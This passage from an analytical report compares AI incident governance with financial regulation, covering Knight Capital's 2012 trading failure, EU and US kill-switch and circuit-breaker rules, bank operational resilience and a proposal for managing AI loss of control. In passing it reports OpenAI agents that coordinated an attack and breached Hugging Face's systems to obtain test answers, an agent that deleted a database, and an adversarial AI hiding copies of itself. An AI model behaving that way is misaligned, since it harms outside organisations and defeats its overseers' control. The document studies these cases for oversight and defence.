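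The terms were stricter for the separate review of the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Companies have reason to worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival, but a public authority could keep a report secret and still act on it.

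METR wants independent investigators to establish the facts of an incident and its causes in training, and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that this could take weeks or months, though narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* goes further and wants the law to require investigations of incidents above a set severity. The commenter's model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the US.

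Speed is the main difficulty with this proposal. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and a full investigation before the restart could have made it several times longer. A law could avoid this delay by letting the investigation of causes continue after the restart. The company would stop on its own initiative, and an authority would check a short list of restart conditions within a fixed number of days. The authority would need staff who can judge an attack exercise, and it would probably have to hire them from the same small group of specialists that the companies employ.

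A compulsory stop could also discourage honest reporting, because a company could avoid the stop by describing an escape as a minor fault. The trigger should therefore be something others can confirm, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems. Hugging Face could have reported such an entry without OpenAI's help if it had known whose agents were responsible. But OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations, so the law would also need a severity threshold. Otherwise the authority would spend its time on minor cases, such as an agent opening a page it should not have seen.

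## Trading algorithms under laws that require kill switches and circuit breakers

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its agents, but firms that trade shares by computer have less freedom. US and EU law require them to limit what their programs can do, and EU law also requires a way to cancel all their orders at once. Stock exchanges halt trading for everybody when prices fall too far. Many of the programs these laws cover are ordinary software, but like AI agents they can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is happening.

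### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

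The program, called SMARS, filled a customer's order, known as the *parent* order, by sending smaller *child* orders to exchanges. Knight wrote new code to take part in a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. This code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

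Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without limit if it was switched on.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages gave little protection, because the scheme that used it did not open until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

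Power Peg processed 212 small orders and traded more than 397 million shares for them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

Knight had some warning. From 8:01 AM, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading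 was heavy.

Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset limit on the capital the firm puts at risk. It must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

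The SEC found that Knight fell short on all of these points. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would have needed no information about Power Peg, because trades of 5,000 shares on a customer's order for 500 are wrong whatever the cause. Knight also had no automatic block tied to the firm's total exposure, no written procedure for installing code in SMARS, and no requirement that a second technician check the installation.

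Before the rule took effect, Knight assessed itself and concluded that it complied. It mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a disaster recovery exercise. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

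The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect SMARS; it did not find that Knight was unable to do so. SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so an engineer who disconnected it without knowing the cause of the problem would have stopped a large business on suspicion. A written rule could have made that decision easier, such as one requiring staff to disconnect any router whose trades exceeded its customers' orders if nobody could explain the difference within two minutes. Under that rule, Knight would have lost about $20 million, assuming the losses built up evenly at about $10 million a minute.

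Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A $12 million penalty was unlikely to motivate a firm that had not protected itself against a loss of $460 million. The penalty may have had more effect on other brokers, which could learn from the order which controls the SEC expected. But an inspector who had asked Knight in 2011 to show how it would stop SMARS could have found the weakness before anybody lost money.

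### The European rules, article by article

EU law specifies the engineering in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The table lists its main duties and what each might have changed at Knight.

| Article | Duty | Possible effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | A person named by senior management reviews and approves important changes, and the firm records who made them | A reviewer might have noticed the missed server |
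| 6 and 7 | Test the algorithm with the exchange's systems, and test its behaviour away from live trading | Probably little, because the mistake happened during installation |
| 8 | Before deployment, set limits on the number of instruments and markets, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders | A limit would have capped the damage if software enforced it |
| 9 | Assess all systems and controls every year, with an internal audit and senior managers' approval | Uncertain, since Knight's own reviews missed the problem |
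| 10 | Test the systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | A test might have exposed the slow monitoring screen |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Staff could have cancelled waiting orders but not completed trades |
| 14 | Keep a continuity plan, test it every year, and include a policy on using the kill function | Staff might have known when to disconnect |
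| 15 | Block orders automatically if their price, size or number exceeds a limit | The program could have stopped within seconds |
| 16 | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Staff would have had a clear alarm |

Article 12 requires firms to have a *kill function*, an emergency stop that cancels orders. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling all the others. Cancelling orders would not have been enough for Knight, because SMARS would have sent new ones. The firm must also shut down the program, which Article 14 covers.

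Stopping a trading algorithm can itself cause harm. Some trading firms continuously offer to buy and sell, and other investors rely on those offers. If a large firm suddenly withdrew, prices could jump, and the firm might be left holding shares that its program was about to sell. Article 14 therefore requires the firm's plan to allow a shutdown that does not disrupt the market, and to include another way to manage the firm's open orders and positions.

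Article 15 probably offers the best protection against a failure like Knight's, because part of it works automatically. An *execution throttle* counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a preset number, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Knight's program made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A throttle set at 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds. If losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost a little over $1 million. An alert within five seconds also helps, but a person still has to read it, believe it and respond.

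The stress test in Article 10 would suit other industries. A similar rule could require a robotaxi company to show that its remote workers can handle twice as many requests as they received in their busiest hour of the past six months. The multiplier is crude, since a real emergency may bring five times the usual load. But an inspector can easily check it, and the test gets harder as the company grows.

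### Market-wide trading halts

Controls at one firm cannot stop a crash in which thousands of firms sell at once, each within its own limits. US exchanges therefore have *market-wide circuit breakers*, which halt trading in all shares after a large fall. The SEC traces them to 1988, after the October 1987 crash. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell by 250 points, and for two hours if it fell by 400. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises, so such thresholds need regular revision.

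The present system is based on percentage falls in the S&P 500, which IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) describes as a better measure of the broad market. The SEC gives three thresholds, measured from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 PM, and each halt can occur only once a day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. If the index closed at 3,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday would be 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400.

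Before 2020 the breakers had tripped on only one day, 27 October 1997. As the coronavirus spread in 2020, the 7% breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The exchanges also pause individual stocks after sharp price moves. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges had such a pause that month, compared with 1.4% in January.

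Supporters argue that a halt gives people time to read the news, raise cash and correct mistakes. The main objection is the *magnet effect*. As the index approaches a fall of 7%, investors who need cash may fear that a halt will trap them, so they sell immediately. Their sales push the index to the threshold, so the breaker speeds up the fall it was supposed to slow.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, studied trading around the four halts and found instead that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and that selling pressure eased and returns became more stable afterward. The evidence on the cost of trading is less clear. The federation reports in its abstract that the cost fell after trading resumed, but Investment Executive reports that the study found wider gaps between buying and selling prices after a breaker tripped. Both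 could be true if the gaps first widened and then narrowed.

These results give only limited support for the halts. They come from four events within ten days, during a crisis in which governments and central banks were also intervening. Prices often steady after a sharp fall anyway, and nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without a halt. The trade body that judged the system also represents the exchanges that designed it. The trading firm Optiver agrees in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the halts worked well, but points out that US markets lack coordinated rules for the hours before the opening.

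China's experience in January 2016 supports the critics. Its new breakers paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Both tripped on the first day of use and again three days later, and the authorities then suspended the system. After the first halt, a further fall of only two points would close the market, so investors had good reason to sell quickly. In the US the gap between the first halt and closure is 13 points, from 7% to 20%, with another pause in between. A breaker's effect on behaviour therefore depends on its thresholds, and designers in other fields should expect to revise theirs. US exchanges review their system whenever the market falls by 5%, according to the SEC.

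### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate controls to block bad orders. Many ran these controls on an internal server that every order had to pass through. Firms usually introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

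The weaknesses were mostly in testing, paperwork and expertise. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. Some self-assessments left out whole subjects, such as outsourced technology. In some firms, the compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms that bought algorithms did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

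The review is evidence that detailed rules can change what firms do, since the FCA saw better self-assessments than in its 2018 review. But the FCA relied on documents, data requests and meetings, and its published findings do not mention the kill function or report any test in which a firm had to use it. A supervisor could learn more by asking a firm to cancel all its orders, either during a quiet period or in a simulation, and timing how long it takes.

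In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls on orders, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains what supervisors should expect. Firms need *hard blocks*, which are limits that a trader cannot override or evade by splitting an order. They should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch loops, which is the control SMARS lacked. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to stop it without the supplier's consent.

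The regulation does not mention AI, but ESMA (2026) added a section on AI because traders now use it widely. One concern is that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains a model every night, and the model's average order grows by 0.5% each time. No single night's change looks important, but after 100 nights the orders are about 65% larger. The firm can detect this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one instead of the previous night's.

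ESMA says firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a model. It wants firms to account for the full range of signals from AI models when they set limits, including models that can give different outputs for the same input. It also expects firms to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That will be hard with a large neural network, and an explanation does not stop a bad order. Limits protect more dependably because they work regardless of what caused the model to trade.

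ESMA recommends writing hard blocks into the algorithm where possible. For a trained model, it is better to put them on a separate server, as the FCA saw at many firms. Like the monitor in the Simplex architecture, the server runs a short program that engineers can verify, which checks the output of a complicated one that they cannot. If many firms' models reacted to the same news in the same way, each firm's orders might still be within its limits, leaving the market-wide halt as the only safeguard against a crash.

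### A proposal for AI that escapes control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the idea of circuit breakers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control. It considers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and distinguishes two causes.

Loss of control is *accidental* when it results from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For example, AI agents trading electricity might react to one another so fast that they exhaust a region's supply before anyone can intervene. Loss of control is *adversarial* when an AI system deliberately works against human control. Gruetzemacher argues that automatic breakers suit accidental loss of control, because disconnecting the systems from each other ends the trouble. Engineers can set up the breakers in advance and design them for a quick restart. An adversarial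 system would adapt to a fixed response, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

He also sorts responses into three classes by severity:

| Class | Automatic breakers for accidents | Authorised measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch off or isolate systems at one site | Watch the system more closely and isolate it |
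| 1 | Divide national networks and limit computing power | Shut down networks and deny computing power, with other countries' help |
| 2 | Shut systems down across borders | Shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic damage |

Gruetzemacher warns that automatic breakers generally do not suit Class 2, because a false alarm would be a disaster. If 500 data centres each had a breaker that tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be about one false alarm a week. That is tolerable if each one affects a single building for a few minutes, but not if any of them could disconnect a country.

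He thinks the damage that triggers a measure should be roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. This leaves out how sure the decision-makers are that the threat is real. If a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent damage *D* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. With a $2 billion shutdown and $100 billion in threatened damage, officials should act if they think the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. If hospitals and food suppliers had prepared so well that the shutdown cost only $500 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

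That supports the preparations in Gruetzemacher's proposal, which may be its most practical part. He wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, so that leaders will be willing to order one. He also wants barriers that software cannot remove, such as physical switches at power stations and robots that stop unless people periodically renew their authorisation. Much of this preparation would also help in a cyberattack or a severe storm, so it would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control.

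The proposal has a large gap, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges, because it leaves out how to detect and confirm a loss of control, and the choice of response depends on which kind it is. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face show how hard it can be to tell the kinds apart. They coordinated an attack and got through several barriers, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to get the answers to a test, and Gruetzemacher's example of an adversary is a system that seeks power. One solution would be to let a local breaker act first in either case and allow the quick restart only after investigators have ruled out an adversary.

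### How far the comparison with an exchange goes

A stock exchange can enforce a halt because every trade on it goes through its own computers. The US has several exchanges, but they are few, licensed, and subject to common rules. AI models run in many companies' data centres, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it privately, so no single switch can stop them all. The nearest equivalent to an exchange is a company that hosts a popular model. Anthropic, for example, suspended Claude Fable 5 for every customer on the day it received the US government's order. A rule could therefore require large providers to be able to stop the models they host, but they could not stop copies outside their control.

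Exchanges also have an agreed signal for when to halt trading. The S&P 500 is public, changes every few seconds, and measures the fall in prices that the halt is meant to slow. There is no similar index of how well the world's AI systems are behaving, and one based on outages would miss silent degradation. But a provider can track narrower signals within its own firm, such as how many records its agents delete or how many outside computers they contact in a minute, and compare them with a normal day. A sudden rise may have an innocent cause, but so may a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and exchanges halt trading then without first looking for the cause.

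Restarting is also simpler for an exchange than for AI agents. During a halt, records show who owns what, and trading resumes with an auction that sets new prices. Agents stopped partway through a task may have made a payment without arranging the delivery, or changed only part of a database. Gruetzemacher warns that in an adversarial case, a system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to start again when the shutdown ends. He suggests that systems first return in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. For agents, that could mean being allowed to read data but not change it.

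The harm a pause can do also differs. Investors still own the same shares after a 15-minute trading halt, but a hospital or power grid may need its AI system during those 15 minutes. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That is a sound fail-safe for a research laboratory, but in a service that must keep running, it could turn a breaker fault into an outage and would give attackers an easy way to cause one.

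The controls inside trading firms are easier to apply to AI agents than the market-wide halt is. A company that runs agents can cap the number and size of their actions, use a throttle that only a named person can reset, and write down when staff must disconnect a system they do not yet understand. It needs both caps, because a throttle would have stopped Power Peg within seconds but would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request. A limit on the size of each action, like the maximum order value in Article 15, could have blocked that request.

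## Banks that depend on a few AI providers, and the rules for keeping services running

Trading rules limit what a program can do and let people stop it. A bank that stops a program still has to serve the customers who relied on it. A separate body of law, *operational resilience* regulation, covers that duty. It is based on the assumption that every system eventually fails, and supervisors want to know whether customers can still make a payment or report a stolen card when that happens. The quality of a bank's AI model therefore doesn't determine whether the bank complies.

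The rules matter more now that banks get so much of their AI from outside suppliers. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 financial firms, of which 86% used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of reported supplier relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers for 79%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave 44% and 73% for similar measures. However, The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions changed between the surveys, so some of the rise may not be real.

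### The UK method, applied to a chat assistant

Since 2025, UK banks have had to be able to keep their most important services running through a serious disruption. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) summarises the steps they must take. An invented bank that uses a language model to answer customers' messages in its app illustrates these steps.

The bank starts by identifying its *important business services*, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers or the financial system. Here the service is helping customers with their accounts, not the assistant itself. It includes helping people who have lost a card or noticed a fraud.

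The next step is *mapping*, in which the bank lists everything the service depends on, including the model, the cloud it runs on, the login system, the account records and the employees who take over difficult cases. Shelby notes that AI is often missing from these maps because a project team adds it, or another supplier includes it in a product, and nobody updates the register.

The bank then sets an *impact tolerance*, the largest disruption to the service it will accept. For example, it might decide that customers with an urgent problem must never wait more than 30 minutes for help.

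Finally, the bank tests whether it can stay within that tolerance in *severe but plausible scenarios*. Suppose it receives 600 messages an hour. The assistant resolves 450 and passes the other 150 to 25 employees, who handle six each. If the assistant fails, all 600 messages go to those 25 people, and the queue grows by 450 an hour. But if only 60 of the 600 are urgent, ten employees can answer those while the other 15 work through the rest. The bank then stays within its tolerance, although most customers wait a long time. To do this, it needs a way to identify urgent messages without the model, such as a button for reporting stolen cards.

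Besides outages, banks face the risk that a supplier will change a model at short notice, a problem that members of an advisory group raised in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A government order can also cut off access to a model, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026. Employees may not be able to cope with an interruption that long, even if they can manage for an afternoon.

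A limit on waiting time will not detect silent degradation, in which the assistant replies promptly but wrongly. Shelby therefore wants firms to set tolerances for correctness as well. The FCA's definition allows this because it requires a length of time but lets firms add other measures. The invented bank could give the assistant 200 new questions with known answers every morning. If the assistant normally gets 2% wrong, the bank would expect four errors. It could switch to its employees if there were ten or more, which would cause a false alarm about once every four months. If the true error rate rose to 8%, the test would have about a 96% chance of detecting the problem on the first morning. The questions would have to resemble those that customers ask.

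### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. Shelby points out that an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA. The act would therefore cover the bank's assistant without a special rule for AI.

DORA requires yearly tests of the systems behind critical functions. At least every three years, larger firms selected by their supervisors must also undergo a *threat-led penetration test*, in which specialists attack the live systems as a real intruder would. When testing a chat assistant, they might try to trick the model into revealing another customer's details.

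A firm must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. It must then send two further, more detailed reports. As in the AI safety laws of California and New York, no deadline starts until somebody notices the problem.

Firms also need a tested exit plan for each supplier that supports a critical function. To leave a model provider, a bank would have to rewrite its instructions for a different model, repeat its tests and move its connections to customer records. This takes much longer than redirecting traffic, so a plan that only names a replacement provider is of little use.

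DORA also lets European authorities designate critical technology providers, inspect them and make recommendations to them. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. This power is hard to use against a provider that many banks cannot quickly replace, because forcing them to stop using it could cause the disruption DORA is meant to prevent.

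### Who has been designated

The UK has its own regime for *critical third parties*. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* describes these as suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, its banking supervisor (the Prudential Regulation Authority) and the FCA oversee them jointly.

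HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four critical third parties, with effect from 13 July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Treasury added five more on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026) lists the other three as Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, and describes the second group as more varied than the first, with suppliers of investment technology and payments.

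None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's original list, from November 2025, had none either. The EU had designated 19 providers by July, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and offer other companies' models through their clouds, but UK oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors may examine the data centres without examining how Anthropic tests an update.

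Designated providers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (Thomas, 2026) also lists scenario tests, self-assessments, incident reports in several stages and reviews by outside experts. Banks keep all their own duties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation, so a bank cannot treat it as a certificate of quality.

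Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the government for moving slowly. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government may also need to consider specific AI firms. The committee's argument has some force, because a regulator can see how many banks rely on the same model, which no single bank can do. The regulator could then ask an AI developer for advance warning of changes that would affect all those banks at once.

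The argument for waiting is that banks still give AI little authority. Only 2% of the firms that answered the full 2026 survey had agents with broad autonomy. In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that this could change quickly (CNA, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In November, the committee found that the growing abilities of frontier AI were making firms more connected through common technologies and providers (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

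Designation can also be slow. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the first designations took effect three years later. Even if designating an AI developer took half as long, banks could come to depend on it well before oversight began, so regulators need to measure that dependence now. From 2027, UK firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The reports should help if they separate the model from the cloud it runs on.

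### Shelby's gap and his ranking of dependencies

Shelby argues that AI rules and resilience rules have developed separately. AI laws and standards mostly concern whether a model is safe, fair, accurate and well documented, while resilience rules concern whether a service keeps running. A firm can satisfy the AI rules and still depend on a single outside model it cannot replace. He adds that the two subjects usually belong to different departments with different registers, so a bank may assess a model for fairness without linking it to an important service.

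The resilience rules already cover AI, as Shelby says, so the gap in the law is narrower than his title suggests. In its guidance of October 2026, the FCA also tells firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The larger gap is in what firms do. Shelby offers little data on this, but the survey published three months after his paper supports him. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested an exit plan.

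He proposes ranking each AI dependency by how critical it is and how easily the firm could continue without it. A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm can switch to another model in acceptable time. It is *degradable* if employees or simpler software can provide a reduced service within the impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if there is no workable alternative. The examples for the two lower tiers in the table are invented.

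| Tier | Dependency | Example | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | A model that monitors payments, after the bank has scrapped the rules-based program it replaced | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | A chat assistant backed by a staffed contact centre | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
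| 3 | Less critical, but irreducible | A tool that searches old research notes in a way nothing else can | Limit its use and watch for growing reliance |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | A tool that drafts internal emails | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The ranking helps firms focus on the dependencies that could stop a service, but it is misleading if they look at each tool alone. Shelby gives the example of a single provider that supports a chat assistant, internal tools and the checks on new customers. Each use may not be critical by itself, but all of them would fail together if the provider failed. He therefore wants firms to also assess each provider across everything they use it for.

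A dependency can also change tier without anyone deciding to change it. If the bank cuts its contact centre, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though the model and contract stay the same.

### Can people still take over?

Shelby's strongest claim is that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control." He means that a plan for people to take over counts as a control only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work and practise it.

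The claim about numbers is right. Suppose the invented bank cuts its 25 employees to eight because the assistant has improved. Together, the eight can answer 48 messages an hour, but 60 urgent ones arrive, so the queue grows by 12 an hour even if they answer nothing else. After two hours, 24 people are waiting, and a new customer will wait 30 minutes. Any longer outage would exceed the bank's impact tolerance, although its written plan has not changed.

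The evidence on skills is more mixed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found a growth that might become cancerous in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. This may be a loss of skill within months, but the study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

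A study of 5,172 customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had more encouraging results. Some of the workers received suggestions from an AI assistant, and those with two months' experience performed about as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they received it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions.

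The workers in the support study kept answering customers themselves. At the invented bank, the model answers most customers without an employee's help, so employees get less practice with the messages they would have to answer in an outage. The study is therefore weak evidence that they could take over.

Training helps, but its effects fade. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a review of workplace resilience programmes in which the average benefit fell from 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training to 0.07 later. Those programmes taught people to cope with pressure in general, not to work without AI, so the figures are only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues recommend that less experienced workers do some tasks unaided, to reveal whether the AI is hiding a loss of skill. They also recommend that teams practise with the tool switched off and with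 its output degraded.

The invented bank could turn off the assistant for a tenth of its customers for an hour each month, on dates employees do not know in advance, and compare waiting times and mistakes with those in earlier drills. Unlike a meeting about a hypothetical outage, this would test the actual workforce under normal pressure, though it would inconvenience some customers.

### What a second provider buys, and what it costs

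A bank can also fall back on a second model. A year has 8,760 hours, so a model that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of them. If a second provider is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year. Suppose, however, that both run on the same cloud, which is available 99.9% of the time:

| Arrangement | Expected time without a model each year |
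|---|---|
| One provider, available 99.5% of the time | About 44 hours |
| Two independent providers | About 13 minutes |
| The same two providers on one shared cloud | Nearly 9 hours |

The shared cloud accounts for almost all of the nine hours. Adding a third model on that cloud would save at most 13 minutes a year, while moving one of the first two to a separate cloud would save far more.

AI providers can also depend on the same outside companies. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users at the same time. A bank with a direct connection to each model might have kept its access, but it could know this only if it had mapped the route its requests take.

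A yearly percentage also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or worked poorly for more than four hours. OpenAI attributed the outage to a new monitoring program that overloaded the software managing its computers. Engineers had tried the program on a smaller group of machines without trouble. When it brought down the larger groups, they could not easily remove it because the software they needed to do so was overloaded too. A provider could have ten such outages in a year and still be available about 99.5% of the time. A bank with a two-hour tolerance would need a fallback for all ten, but it would not need one for 88 half-hour outages, which add up to about the same downtime.

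Switching takes time too. If the main provider fails 20 times a year and the bank needs ten minutes to notice each failure and redirect its messages, customers lose 200 minutes of service a year, about 15 times the 13 minutes in the table. Automatic switching is faster, but a false alarm may move customers to the weaker model.

The bank can make switching easier by placing a layer of its own software between its services and the models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) describes how such layers can reduce dependence on one supplier in cyber defence. But if the layer fails, the bank's services can lose access to both models. The bank may also have to give up the better model's most useful features if it uses only those that both models share.

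A second provider also has to pass the same security and accuracy tests, and the bank must repeat them when either model changes. Adding a provider means more companies hold customers' data. The bank may have to reserve computing capacity with the second provider, because many other firms could switch to it during a large outage.

If all this costs the invented bank £400,000 a year and reduces its expected outages from 44 hours to nine, the bank pays about £11,500 for each hour of outage avoided. That is poor value if 25 employees can keep the assistant's service within tolerance anyway. It may be good value for a payment-monitoring model in Tier 1, provided the second model is accurate enough. Even then, the spending mainly protects against outages rather than errors, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

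### Unfinished work after the Microsoft outage

Restoring a supplier's service is only part of a recovery. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office software, Microsoft 365, was disrupted for about 24 hours. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, a Eurasia Review column about the consequences, reports Microsoft's explanation that a hidden software fault appeared as network traffic changed and the capacity of its gateways fell. Neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent caused the disruption.

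The institutions that coped best with the outage had people and channels that did not need the failed service. In Hamilton, New Zealand, residents could not pay the council online but could still pay at its counter. In England, NHS Supply Chain had delays to incoming orders and some patient forms, but its warehouses kept working, suppliers could use a separate portal, and employees could telephone customers. Brazil's courts had no equally good alternative for lawyers who needed emailed codes to file documents, so the National Council of Justice suspended deadlines nationwide for two days.

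Hamilton also kept its online services closed after Microsoft had begun to restore its own. The council checked them over the weekend and reopened them one by one, and all were working by Monday afternoon. Although Microsoft could confirm that its software was running again, only the council could find out which payments and applications had gone through.

That check becomes more important when AI agents do the work. Suppose a bank's agent sends 400 payments just before a connection fails and receives confirmation of only 360. The receiving bank's records show that 31 of the other 40 went through. If the agent retries all 40, it makes 31 duplicate payments. If it abandons them, nine people don't get their money. Employees may also have made two of those nine payments by telephone during the outage, which leaves seven for the agent to send.

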